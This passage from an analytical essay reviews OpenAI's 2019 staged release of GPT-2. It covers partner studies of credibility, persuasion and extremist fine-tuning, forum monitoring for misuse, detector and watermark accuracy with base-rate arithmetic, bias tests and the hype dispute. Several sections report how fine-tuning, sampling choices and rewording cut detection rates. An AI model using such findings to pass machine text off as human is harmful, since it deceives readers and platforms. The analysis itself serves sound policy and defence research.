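| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

Each step roughly doubled the size of the model, but the second produced less than a third of the gain of the first. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. OpenAI cited this small final increase when it released the full model.

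OpenAI was right to look at the increase in the score. Anyone could already download the 774-million-parameter model, so the harm from releasing the full model depended on what it added. But the score is a rather rough measure of that.

Two hundred readers per model is too few to detect a small difference. For example, the full model's advantage in its best stories comes from 19 readers who gave it full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the next largest model, and that difference could be due to chance.

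The score also depends on readers, not just models. Solaiman and colleagues report that the models differed more in accuracy than in believability or clarity, but that believability mattered more to readers than accuracy, and they tended to explain inaccuracies away. One reader found a story from the smallest of the three models "very well researched", while another noticed that a story from the same model described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. If many readers are like the first, a model can improve a good deal without its score rising much.

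The study also did not measure how much labour the larger model would save, which was the original worry. A campaign that needs five drafts to get a usable story takes less labour than one that needs ten, even if readers find the finished stories equally credible.

No respondent suggested that a machine had written the story, but the survey did not ask who wrote it. Several suspected fake news. The respondents were better educated and more Democratic than the American public. Kreps and McCain thought this would make them harder to fool, so the public might give higher scores.

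The study had limited time to influence the release. The surveys ran on 16 and 17 October, and OpenAI released the model on 5 November. The company had not said in advance what score would have made it wait.

### Credible but not persuasive

In September, between these two studies, Kreps and McCain ran a larger survey with Miles Brundage of OpenAI. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reports all three. The September survey is the most useful for judging the danger, because it tested whether GPT-2's stories changed anyone's mind.

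The researchers used stories about Central American migrants heading to the United States from the left-leaning *Huffington Post*, the Associated Press and the right-leaning Fox News. The full GPT-2 model wrote 20 continuations of each story's first sentence, and two people ranked them to find the best. Each of the 1,506 respondents read an original article, a GPT-2 version, or a GPT-2 version with a warning that it might contain false or AI-generated content.

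People found stories that suited their politics more credible, even though they weren't told which outlet each came from. The warning made both Republicans and Democrats doubt the *Huffington Post* version. It did not change Democrats' view of the Fox version, which they had hardly believed to begin with.

But none of the stories changed people's views on immigration or their support for a border wall. In a summary for political scientists, Kreps and colleagues wrote that sounding credible is not the same as persuading, "at least not on the topics we studied".

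The qualification is important because most Americans had already made up their minds about immigration, and one article is little exposure. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain argued that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran a disinformation campaign around the 2016 American election, was trying to entrench people's attitudes rather than change them. They also worried that sheer volume might make people stop listening to the news altogether. A survey in which each person reads one story cannot test for either effect.

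Still, this was probably a better argument for releasing GPT-2 than the gain of 0.19, because it bears on whether fake stories do harm at all. OpenAI did not mention it in its November announcement, although the researchers had done their survey almost two months earlier and one of them worked at OpenAI.

### Extremist propaganda

The Middlebury researchers, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, asked whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to mass-produce propaganda. They argued that extremists may care less about fake news than about flooding online discussions with commentary, where ideological slant matters more than facts. Such commentary would suit a model that writes fluently but often gets facts wrong.

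Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from four ideologies: white supremacism, Marxism-Leninism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. Each version quickly picked up the vocabulary of its source. The researchers had no direct measure of ideology, so they compared words and topics, and the outputs sorted fairly cleanly by ideology. There were some lapses. For example, a white-supremacist version attacked Christianity for several sentences before returning to its usual targets. The results show that GPT-2 can imitate extremist writing, but not that the imitations would recruit anybody, since the researchers had not yet tested them on readers. They planned to survey experts and non-experts, and linguists at the institute were going to look for signs that the text was machine-generated.

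The Middlebury team also tested the detector built from Grover. In a small sample, it caught far less of the text from the fine-tuned versions than from ordinary GPT-2, but it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. The team argued that this makes even a poor detector useful. If a network of accounts posts 1,000 messages and the detector flags 20, those flags are good reason to suspect that a language model wrote many of the rest.

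This works for investigating accounts already under suspicion, but much less well for searching a whole platform. A detector that wrongly flags only one in a thousand human posts would produce 1,000 false alarms per million.

OpenAI listed "GPT-2 can be fine-tuned for misuse" among its findings on the day it released the full model. Its partners at Middlebury had demonstrated such misuse, but their demonstration had little bearing on the decision to release the model. The Middlebury team did not compare models of different sizes, so OpenAI could not tell how much the largest would add to what extremists could already do with the public ones. The team also studied only what extremists could do with the models. OpenAI relied on its own monitoring of online forums to learn what they were actually doing, and found little beyond talk of misuse.

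### Oregon and Texas

The University of Oregon was developing "bias probes", inputs designed to reveal what a model tends to write about a subject. OpenAI wanted a large set of them, covering topics from gender and race to whether a model would go along with conspiracy theories. The set was still in development in November, and the bias results that Solaiman and colleagues reported came from OpenAI's own tests. Any later findings from Oregon came too late to inform the public case for release.

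The Texas question was worth asking because OpenAI had itself found that fine-tuning made GPT-2's text harder to detect. *Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text* (Rodriguez, Hay and colleagues, 2022) seems to be the most relevant publication. Its link to the partnership is an inference, based on the fact that three of its five authors worked at the university's Applied Research Laboratories and that OpenAI had thanked one of them, Ravi Srinivasan, for commenting on its report. The researchers found that a detector of fake scientific writing trained on physics adapted well to biomedicine after seeing a few hundred labelled examples. This is more encouraging for a journal that can collect such examples than for anyone facing a new attacker for the first time. The paper appeared more than two years after OpenAI had released the model.

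Universities take a year or two to produce a paper, and OpenAI's whole staged release took nine months, so the delays do not reflect badly on the researchers. A lab that wants outside research to inform a release has to give people access much earlier or accept preliminary findings. OpenAI mostly accepted preliminary findings.

### The weaknesses OpenAI found

Solaiman and colleagues identified three problems with their own scheme, which they called scalability, security and fairness.

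The first problem was that OpenAI negotiated every agreement in detail. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then letting them use several models on the same terms, as some genetics projects do with sensitive data. This seems clearly better, but somebody has to do the vetting. Rowan Zellers had vetted more than 30 teams for Grover, largely by looking them up, and found even that a burden.

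Adding partners also makes a leak more likely. If each partner had, say, a 2% chance of losing control of the model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8% with four partners and about 45% with 30. The true figures are unknown, and OpenAI reported no leak of GPT-2. Still, the added risk is why a lab that is really worried about a model will want few partners and might prefer an interface, where it can cut off a careless user.

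One worry about fairness was that private sharing would harm researchers with little money for computing. A poor research group gains more than a rich one from a finished model because it cannot train its own, but it is also less likely to have the lawyers, contacts at OpenAI or well-known name that would help it get access. All four of OpenAI's partners were American institutions, which was perhaps natural for a San Francisco company's first attempt, but misuse of GPT-2 would not have been limited to the United States. Solaiman and colleagues also warned about conflicts of interest where companies share models commercially, since a lab could favour its customers or exclude its rivals.

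### Were the partners independent?

OpenAI chose the partners, approved their uses of the model, could object to their publications and could end the arrangement with a month's notice. Kreps, McCain and the three Middlebury researchers co-authored the OpenAI report that discussed their findings. Kreps and McCain had early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement, and their paper had a co-author from OpenAI. In their Brookings article, they praised OpenAI for delaying the release.

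However, Kreps paid for the research from her own funds, and she and McCain declared no other relationship with interested parties. A political science journal published the paper, and the data and code are public, so anyone can check the analysis. Their first survey used a model that anyone could download, so it did not depend on OpenAI's goodwill. Both groups published results showing that GPT-2 could be misused, and there is no sign that OpenAI tried to stop them.

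The last of these is weaker evidence than it seems. A finding that GPT-2 fools people would embarrass most companies, but it supported OpenAI's earlier public claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. OpenAI would have found it awkward to learn in the summer of 2019 that the model was harmless, or in November, when it wanted to complete its plan, that the largest model was much more dangerous than the one before. Cornell's results suited OpenAI both times. This is most likely a coincidence, since the survey designs are public and look reasonable, but readers had to trust that OpenAI had not picked partners who already shared its concerns. Someone like Zellers, who thought the danger was slight and wanted the model released, would have been a useful fifth partner.

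A more basic problem is that a developer decides which questions outsiders can study. None of the four partners studied whether withholding GPT-2 did any good or how the delay hindered other researchers.

Developers would not pick their own examiners if someone else chose the researchers. In May 2022, four Stanford University researchers, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, proposed a "foundation models review board" in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*. Foundation models are large models, such as GPT-3, that people can adapt to many tasks. Such a board could select researchers, delay a publication, and publish its reasons. However, developers would still need to hand over their models, and a lab that disliked the board's conclusions could presumably stop co-operating unless a law required it to continue.

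### Partner studies of GPT-3

OpenAI continued to give researchers early access when it introduced GPT-3 in 2020. Two of the Middlebury researchers, McGuffie and Newhouse, tested it that year and found it considerably better than GPT-2 at producing extremist text, without any fine-tuning. The Middlebury study of GPT-2 could not have been done through the interface alone, but GPT-3 could produce such text that way. Keeping the weights private was therefore no longer enough to prevent this kind of misuse, and OpenAI would also have to monitor how people used the interface.

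Kreps took part in a field experiment with GPT-3 in the same year. The researchers wrote advocacy letters on six political issues, used them to prompt GPT-3 to write hundreds more, and sent about 35,000 emails to 7,200 American state legislators. On three issues, legislators answered GPT-3's letters as often as the human-written ones. On the other three, they answered GPT-3's letters slightly less often, by 2 percent on average. This is stronger evidence than a survey because the legislators did not know they were in an experiment and had to decide whether to spend time on a reply.

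Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested GPT-3 on a range of disinformation tasks. *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021) reported that opposition to American sanctions on China was about twice as high among people who had read five short anti-sanctions messages that GPT-3 wrote and humans selected. Kreps and her colleagues had found no such effect on views about immigration. The two results are compatible, since far fewer people have firm views about sanctions on China than about immigration, and five pointed arguments are a stronger attempt at persuasion than one news story.

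Later research has provided much stronger evidence that language models can persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with 19 language models, and the models changed people's opinions. Training and prompting a model to persuade mattered more than its size, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

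## What OpenAI's 2019 reports concluded

While its partners worked, OpenAI also did its own research. It published the results in two blog posts, in August and November 2019, and in two editions of the longer report by Solaiman and colleagues. The posts give each finding a few sentences, and the evidence behind the findings varies a lot.

| Finding | Post | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labs can coordinate on releases, with difficulty | August | Talks with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the restraint of a few labs |
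| People find GPT-2's text convincing | Both | Cornell's surveys |
| Extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 | November | Middlebury's experiments |
| Detecting GPT-2's text is hard | Both | OpenAI's own tests and other published research |
| There is no strong evidence of misuse | November | OpenAI's monitoring of public forums |
| The field needs standards for studying bias | November | OpenAI's own small tests |

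The finding on misuse mattered most for the release because OpenAI had said in August that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plans.

### Monitoring for misuse

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three tiers:

- people with little skill or money, who might act out of ideology or curiosity;
- people who can program reasonably well and would build a malicious product, such as a tool for web spam;
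- "advanced persistent threats", the computer-security term for skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as hackers working for a state.

OpenAI warned that even unskilled people could do damage, and gave the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users sent it offensive phrases until it repeated them, and Microsoft removed it and apologised. Nobody was likely to corrupt GPT-2's training data in this way, because OpenAI had already finished training the model, but people could still steer it with malicious prompts.

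OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, because it thought public discussion could be an early sign of private work. It also consulted security experts and policymakers in defence and intelligence. After the February announcement, it found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, including a few explicit plans. These people seemed to understand little about machine learning, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. By November people were discussing spam and phishing, but OpenAI had seen nobody write code or instructions. Some developers had built bots that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord. The bots had innocent uses, and although malicious groups also organise on those services, OpenAI judged the immediate risk minimal. It concluded that threats from the two lower tiers were "not as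 immediate as we previously thought".

This is decent evidence about amateurs, who tend to swap tools in public. Their inactivity is also plausibly explained by the difficulty of getting GPT-2 to write convincing template messages consistently without a person checking them. However, Solaiman and colleagues do not name the forums or say how many posts they read, so nobody else can repeat the exercise. A spammer with a profitable tool would also have had good reason not to post about it. OpenAI was looking for discussion and code, not for text written by GPT-2, which it could not have recognised reliably anyway.

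OpenAI admitted that it could not observe the top tier. It said that governments and specialist companies were better placed to track such groups, and that it could not devote significant resources to doing so. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but gave no details.

For illustration, suppose OpenAI initially saw a 50% chance that amateurs were building something with GPT-2 and a 50% chance that states were. If monitoring forums would catch 80% of amateur projects, finding nothing should lower the probability of an amateur project to about 17%. If it would catch 5% of state projects, finding nothing should lower the probability of a state project only to about 49%. OpenAI therefore learned almost nothing from the monitoring about states, which had the most resources and which it considered among the most likely to misuse the model.

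Solaiman and colleagues also worried about tools that did not exist yet. Because spam was still hard to automate, they expected someone to eventually build a public interface for producing synthetic text in bulk. They compared it to the DeepFakes app for faking videos and to LOIC, a program that lets unskilled people help knock a website offline. In 2020, OpenAI opened an interface to a much stronger model but controlled who could use it.

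### Detecting GPT-2's text

If platforms could reliably recognise machine-written text, they could remove it, and releasing GPT-2 would matter less. OpenAI tested several detectors.

The detector OpenAI published in May 2019 mostly counted words. It used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to give each word and two-word phrase a weight, add up the weights for a document, and convert the total into a probability that a machine wrote it. Clark, Radford and Wu reported its accuracy in their notes on the detector, both for text from unrestricted sampling, in which the model may draw any token, and for text from top-k sampling with k set to 40. Random guessing would score 50%.

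| Parameters of the model that wrote the text | Accuracy, unrestricted sampling | Accuracy, top-k sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 355 million | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774 million | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 74.3% | 92.7% |

OpenAI's headline figures of 88% and 74% are for text generated without top-k sampling, which is harder to detect. Top-k sampling changes the mix of words by excluding improbable ones. Names are often improbable, so the model uses too few of them and too many pronouns. People who want good prose usually restrict the sampling, so the higher top-k figures may better reflect how well a detector would have worked in 2019, at least against anyone who wasn't trying to evade it.

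Anyone with the model's weights could easily make its text harder to detect by fine-tuning it. When OpenAI fine-tuned the full model on Amazon reviews, the detection rate for top-k text fell from 92.7% to 70.2%. Clark and colleagues attributed about half of the fall to length, because reviews are shorter than web pages and short texts are harder to classify. That leaves a loss of about 11 points from fine-tuning itself.

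In November OpenAI published a stronger detector, a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned to distinguish GPT-2's output from the web pages in WebText. It identified the full model's text with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI thought it helped that RoBERTa reads a passage in both directions, whereas GPT-2 reads only from left to right.

The 95% accuracy depended on the text used for training and testing. A version trained only on top-k text from the full model scored about 99% on more top-k text, but 50% on unrestricted text, no better than guessing. OpenAI got the most robust results by training on text produced by nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%. A detector trained on nucleus samples from the full model scored between 94% and 97% on text from all four models and all three sampling methods.

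Detectors trained on a large model's text worked well on text from smaller models, but detectors trained on a small model's text did not work well on text from larger ones. A detector trained on the smallest GPT-2's unrestricted text was 99% accurate on that model and 85% accurate on the largest. This is a problem for staged release because defenders who have only the small model will build a detector that works less well on the larger model released later. OpenAI partly solved this by publishing samples from the unreleased models.

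Length mattered too. The detector passed 90% accuracy at around 70 English words, which is longer than many social media posts.

An attacker also has to get past human readers. Solaiman and colleagues cite a study by Ippolito and others in which top-k text was much harder for people to identify than text from the other two methods, while it was easier for software. A propagandist who chose top-k sampling to fool readers would therefore make the text easier for software to catch. In the same study, workers hired online did no better than chance, while students who had first gone through some examples together did much better.

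### Why 95% is not enough

OpenAI did not think its detector was accurate enough to use alone. In August it had written that a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s.

The requirement is so strict because synthetic text is likely to be rare. OpenAI tested its detector on 5,000 human texts and 5,000 synthetic ones, but on a real platform people would write nearly all the posts. If 1% of a million posts were synthetic, a detector that is right 95% of the time on each kind would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts and 49,500 of the 990,000 genuine ones. Only about 16% of the flagged posts would be synthetic.

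In general, if a share p of posts is synthetic, and the detector catches a share c of them and wrongly flags a share f of the genuine ones, then

share of flags that are correct = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

The table applies this to a million posts with p at 1%.

| Detector | Synthetic posts flagged | Genuine posts flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate on each kind | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
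| 99.9% accurate on each kind | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% accurate on each kind | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |
| Catches half, wrongly flags 0.1% | 5,000 | 990 | 83% |

Judging by the last row, a single accuracy figure is a slightly misleading way to state the requirement. A detector that misses half the synthetic posts is still quite useful if it almost never flags a real person's writing. OpenAI said a detector needed to catch "a significant fraction" of synthetic text with very few false positives, which is a better target than 99.9% accuracy on all text. Operators can get closer to that target by flagging only the most suspicious texts.

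The share of synthetic posts matters as much as the quality of the detector. If half the posts were synthetic, 95% of the posts flagged by a 95%-accurate detector would be flagged correctly. This is why detectors work best on accounts already under suspicion, where synthetic posts are likely to be more common.

Platforms mostly find fake accounts through metadata, such as how quickly someone writes, how many accounts share an internet address, and who is connected to whom. OpenAI recommended combining detectors with metadata, human judgement and public education. The platforms' existing methods also somewhat reassured OpenAI, because a network of fake accounts leaves the same traces whether people or machines write its posts. This was arguably a better reason to release GPT-2 than the detection results, though it relies on companies' general descriptions of their own work.

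### The dispute over the best detector

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) argued for publishing generators because Grover identified its own articles with 92% accuracy, while the best existing detectors reached 73%.

Their explanation is based on how a model samples text. With unrestricted sampling, the model sometimes draws an odd word, continues from it, and drifts further from human writing as the article gets longer. Nucleus sampling reduces the drift by excluding the tail of least likely words, but this leaves a different trace, because human writers use such words now and then. If the model draws from the top 96% of the probability, then by Zellers's reasoning a human text of n words has a 0.96ⁿ chance of staying within that range throughout, which is about 1.7% for 100 words and about one in 700 million for 500. But the detector has to identify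 where the tail begins, which depends on the generator's probabilities. A detector with similar probabilities should find it more easily.

The headline comparison overstates the advantage, since the Grover detector that scored 92% had 1.5 billion parameters and its rivals had at most about 355 million. In the full results for text from the largest Grover, the gap is smaller between detectors of similar size. (The rivals also do slightly worse there than the headline 73%.)

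| Detector's approximate size | Built on Grover | Built on GPT-2 | Built on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.6% | not tested | not tested |
| 355 million | 79.5% | 70.1% | 68.0% |
| 124 million | 71.3% | 67.7% | 67.2% |

Zellers and colleagues had found that Grover was the best detector of its own text, but OpenAI's RoBERTa detector beat a GPT-2 detector of equal capacity at identifying GPT-2 text. This did not quite test Zellers's claim, because the GPT-2 detector was smaller than the 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote the text. But Grover also beat other detectors of its own size, so the two results do conflict.

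One possible reason is that RoBERTa is a better-trained successor to BERT. Another is that Zellers's team trained each detector on only 5,000 machine-written articles, all of them news, while OpenAI could generate as much text as it liked. Prior knowledge of the generator's patterns probably helps more when examples are scarce. Neither team ran the other's detector on the other's data, which would have been the obvious way to settle the question.

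How well defenders can do without the largest model's weights also matters for the release decision. Zellers's team tested something close to this. A detector trained on 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover, with the rest of its 5,000 from the next size down, reached about 78% accuracy. Without the smaller model's articles, accuracy stayed at around 50%. So a public medium-sized model and a few samples from the unreleased one get defenders well above chance, but far short of 92%. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that releasing a generator helps defenders, but replied that it also enables misuse, which no defence reliably stops. That seems right, and Zellers's results do not show which effect is larger. OpenAI faced the same trade-off with its own detector, which it published knowing that attackers could test their text against it.

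### What became of the detectors

OpenAI expected detection to get harder as models grew. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) announced its next detector, which was designed for text from newer models. In OpenAI's tests, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. At those rates, it would flag 2,600 synthetic posts and 89,100 genuine ones among the million posts above, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI warned users not to rely on it as their main evidence, and withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

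Other companies later built much better detectors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one based on RoBERTa. The commercial detectors did better, and one of them, Pangram, made almost no errors of either kind on the study's texts. It was the only detector that could meet a 0.5% cap on false accusations and still catch AI text. OpenAI's pessimism in 2019 therefore seems somewhat excessive, at least for the kinds of text in that study. But even at the cap, a detector that caught every synthetic post in the example would also flag 4,950 genuine ones, about a third of all its flags.

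Developers have started to watermark text as their models write it, adding a statistical pattern that software can detect but readers cannot notice. European Union rules now require providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. Anthropic said it would watermark the text of new Claude models worldwide from August 2026, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published that October, OpenAI called text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". For example, OpenAI's own watermark catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words, as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

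Watermarks are also relevant to whether to publish weights. The developer applies the watermark while generating the text, so it works best when the model stays on the developer's servers. People who run their own copy can usually generate text without it.

### Bias

To test for bias, OpenAI's researchers gave each of the two largest models the opening of a sentence, collected at least 100 continuations, and sorted them into categories. Both models tended to make "the criminal" a man and to describe police suspects as white or black. Victims were slightly more often men, but the men were mostly shot, beaten or stabbed, while the women more often suffered sexual or domestic violence. Sentences about God were usually Christian. When the researchers typed "Every day I eat two bananas" in Bangla into the 774-million-parameter model, one output was nonsense in Bangla script and another was English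 text containing what looked like a citation about men and women in politics.

The tests are a reasonable illustration of how a model absorbs its training data, but a weak measurement of bias. Solaiman and colleagues pointed out that some results resemble American crime statistics, and that a different opening word might change the results. With only 100 continuations from each model, the tests could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points between the two, so the finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that the models did not differ. OpenAI said that the tests were not comprehensive and that the field needed shared methods.

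OpenAI put its findings into a model card, a short public document that describes what a model is for and where it fails. In the card, quoted in Hugging Face's *Add model card*, OpenAI recommended against using GPT-2 in systems that interact with people unless the developers first studied the relevant biases. OpenAI could not enforce this advice, because by November anyone could download all four models.

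### Three recommendations

Solaiman and colleagues ended with three recommendations for AI researchers.

OpenAI had found it difficult to weigh harms and benefits before publication and wanted principled frameworks for doing so. This amounts to admitting that it had made its own decisions by judgement. It hoped its joint project with the Partnership on AI would help, and reported that some of the Partnership's members were already trying out the project's ideas. Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon, for example, had a steering committee from the Partnership advise them on a contest for detecting fake videos.

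**Shared risk analysis.** The reports called for more outsiders to study models before release. They also called for better legal and technical arrangements for this work, since OpenAI's negotiations with its partners had been slow.

**Channels between labs.** Before February 2019, OpenAI did not know whether or when other labs would publish similar systems, and afterwards it mostly failed to find out how far replication efforts had got. The effect of releasing a model depends on what others release, so labs that keep their work secret until publication can only partly predict that effect. OpenAI accepted that labs have legitimate reasons for secrecy, but encouraged them to experiment with ways to communicate.

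The recommendation about channels is probably the best supported, because OpenAI ran into the problem repeatedly. It is also the hardest to carry out, since competitors would have to tell one another about unreleased products. None of the three recommendations specifies what finding should stop a release.

### Did the delay work, or was the threat small?

OpenAI cited the lack of misuse as one reason for releasing the full model, along with the useful applications it had seen, its research on detection and bias, and other labs' caution. The lack of misuse was a reasonable basis for that one decision. If spammers had ignored a model nearly as good as the largest, they were unlikely to suddenly start using the largest.

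The small amount of misuse OpenAI observed is much weaker evidence about whether staged release was a good policy. OpenAI could have seen little misuse because the delay prevented it, because GPT-2 was never much use to attackers, or because some misuse went undetected. Zellers had argued in The Gradient that GPT-2 was of little use to attackers, and OpenAI's own remark about the difficulty of automating spam also suggests this. To separate these explanations, one would want to compare GPT-2 with a similar model that was released in full in February 2019 and monitored in the same way, but there was no such model.

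Autumn 2019 offers the closest thing to a test of the delay's effect. Near-equivalents of the full GPT-2 were public from late August, when the Brown students published theirs. If the delay had been holding back people who were ready to misuse such a model, some of them should have started then, but OpenAI had reported no such misuse by 5 November. This favours the view that the threat was small, but only modestly, because ten weeks is a short time to build a tool and Solaiman and colleagues thought attackers would be slow to adopt one.

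The policy may also have created some of the talk of misuse that OpenAI was monitoring. OpenAI believed that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the early talk, and much of that coverage was about the decision to withhold the model. A quiet release might have produced less talk, though not necessarily less misuse.

Solaiman and colleagues expected that misusing language models would come to require less skill and fewer resources. Developers were already building websites where anyone could try GPT-2 without writing code, and Hugging Face had made the smallest model run on an iPhone. OpenAI therefore did not expect its November 2019 finding about the threat to hold for long.

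## The charge that staged release was hype or theater

Most criticism of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 dates from the few weeks after the February 2019 announcement, before OpenAI could defend itself with partners, monitoring results or even the term "staged release". Critics often accused OpenAI of hype, but they meant different things by it. Some thought OpenAI wanted attention. Others thought that GPT-2 was ordinary research, that withholding it would do no good and would damage open science, or that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger.

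People who made one of these charges often rejected another. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thought GPT-2 was unremarkable but agreed that fake text was a real risk. Jeremy Howard thought the model was remarkable and that people would misuse it, but he could not decide whether OpenAI should release it.

### Publicity

OpenAI let a small number of journalists use the full model before the announcement, on the condition that they not publish until a set day. Matt Gardner, a language-processing researcher, complained on Twitter that no researcher he knew of had seen the large model and that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up", The Next Web reported. François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, called the decision a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed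 machine-learning research at Nvidia, called it "Malicious BS" in a tweet that The Lowdown Blog (2019) reproduced from The Verge.

Ryan Lowe, then a PhD student at McGill University, explained the theory that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity more clearly than most people who believed it. He disclosed in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that he had been an intern at OpenAI in 2017. The theory starts from the fact that news outlets cover AI research more when they can write that AI is dangerous. Withholding the model would get OpenAI that coverage, which would make its safety work look more valuable, and as a non-profit it could also expect more donations. OpenAI's creation of a company for investors less than a month later also fits the theory, though Lowe wrote before that happened.

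The words "too dangerous" do not appear in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2. They appeared in headlines such as WIRED's *The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public* and The Independent's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, in which Cockburn (2019) attributed the judgement to OpenAI itself. The Guardian told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the model "due to our concerns about malicious applications", and that it was unsure about the decision. A few days after the announcement, two OpenAI policy researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, said they were not highly confident that people would use GPT-2 for more good than harm, which someone could say even about a model that is probably harmless.

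"Too dangerous to release" fairly summarizes what OpenAI did but overstates how sure it was. When OpenAI published the full model in November, the computer-security company Sophos (2019) still wrote that its creators had initially deemed it too dangerous. Even some experts argued with the headline instead of the announcement. In an interview with The Verge, reproduced by TechYes (2019), the researcher Delip Rao said the words "too dangerous" had been "casually thrown out" without much thought or experimentation. His complaint about experimentation is stronger, because OpenAI had not measured how much GPT-2 would help anyone do harm.

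OpenAI still bears some responsibility for the headlines, because it wanted the press to write about the risk. Jack Clark, its policy director and a former Bloomberg reporter, explained the approach on the day of the announcement in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*. He compared GPT-2 to a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil on the lawn. Most manufacturers would not lead their press strategy with the leak, but OpenAI more or less had. It knew journalists thought the harms of AI got too little coverage, and hoped a concrete case would produce a better discussion.

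The critics were right that OpenAI planned the publicity, but they disagreed with OpenAI about its purpose. If the aim was a better discussion, the first week went badly, and Clark spent part of it on Twitter trying to calm people down. Later assessments were more favourable. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was "a useful experiment", though OpenAI was a member of his organisation. A writer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also credited OpenAI with fostering a public debate.

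### Why a warning sounded like a boast

Shevlane has a good explanation for the hostility. A lab that says its model can do something new and dangerous is also claiming novelty, which earns credit in a scientific field. University researchers already believed that industry labs got more than their share of citations because they marketed their papers better, so they saw OpenAI's warning as a bid for credit.

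Many researchers also saw the public's view of AI as a shared resource that OpenAI was damaging. They worried that exaggerated expectations would lead to disappointment and a loss of funding, which the field calls an "AI winter", so they usually played down the pace of progress in public. A Cambridge PhD student told Shevlane that there were two conversations about the risks of AI, a quiet one among researchers and another for everybody else. OpenAI had discussed with reporters the risks that researchers usually discussed among themselves. One researcher who agreed with withholding the model still tweeted that OpenAI had explained the decision in the wrong way to the wrong audience.

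If Shevlane is right, researchers will accuse almost any lab of hype if it warns the public about its own model, whether or not the warning is sincere. So the number of people who made the accusation in 2019 is weak evidence that it was true.

### Telling a stunt from a sincere decision

Staged release could have done some good or very little whether it was sincere or a stunt, so we can't infer OpenAI's motives from the results. Better evidence would come from what OpenAI did when it had a choice between getting attention and reducing risk.

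| Evidence | What a stunt would predict | What a sincere decision would predict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern before the launch | Little | Some, in writing | OpenAI staff had raised the issue in print in 2018 |
| Access to the full model | Journalists first | Researchers at least as early | Journalists first |
| Weak samples | OpenAI hides them | OpenAI publishes them | OpenAI published hundreds of unselected samples |
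| Work after the headlines | It fades | It continues | It continued for nine months |
| Private messages from before the launch | Talk of coverage and investors | Talk of misuse | Only staff members' later recollections are available |

The written record begins with *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by academics, mainly from Oxford and Cambridge, with OpenAI staff and others. It left open whether researchers should sometimes withhold or delay findings for security reasons. A co-author who worked at OpenAI later told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" and that doing something was harder. Like the Charter, the report shows that the concern predated the announcement, but the remark suggests that some people at OpenAI were looking for an occasion to act on it.

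The senior OpenAI member whom Shevlane interviewed said that staff showed people the output of early versions of the model during 2018, and that some of them told him not to release it before the American midterm elections in November. He recalled generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit around the turn of the year and posting samples to colleagues, noting how many attempts each had taken, which made them more worried. He said they wanted to withhold the model because of possible misuse, but that it was "also a symbolic thing", and that they had expected a bad reaction.

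He was recalling this in about 2020 and had an interest in telling it favorably. But if he had been inventing a flattering account, he would probably have left out the symbolism, which is close to what the critics meant by theater. OpenAI had announced the decision as an experiment in publication norms, though, so its symbolic purpose was fairly open.

Lowe, asking whether OpenAI had oversold the model, noted that the company had stated how many tries each hand-picked sample took, which he rarely saw in other papers, including his own. A lab that only wanted to amaze people would have had no reason to disclose this. OpenAI had also asked outsiders to comment on the announcement, including Sam Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, and the law scholars Ryan Calo and Rebecca Crootof. This does not resolve Gardner's complaint, since commenting on a draft is different from testing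 a model.

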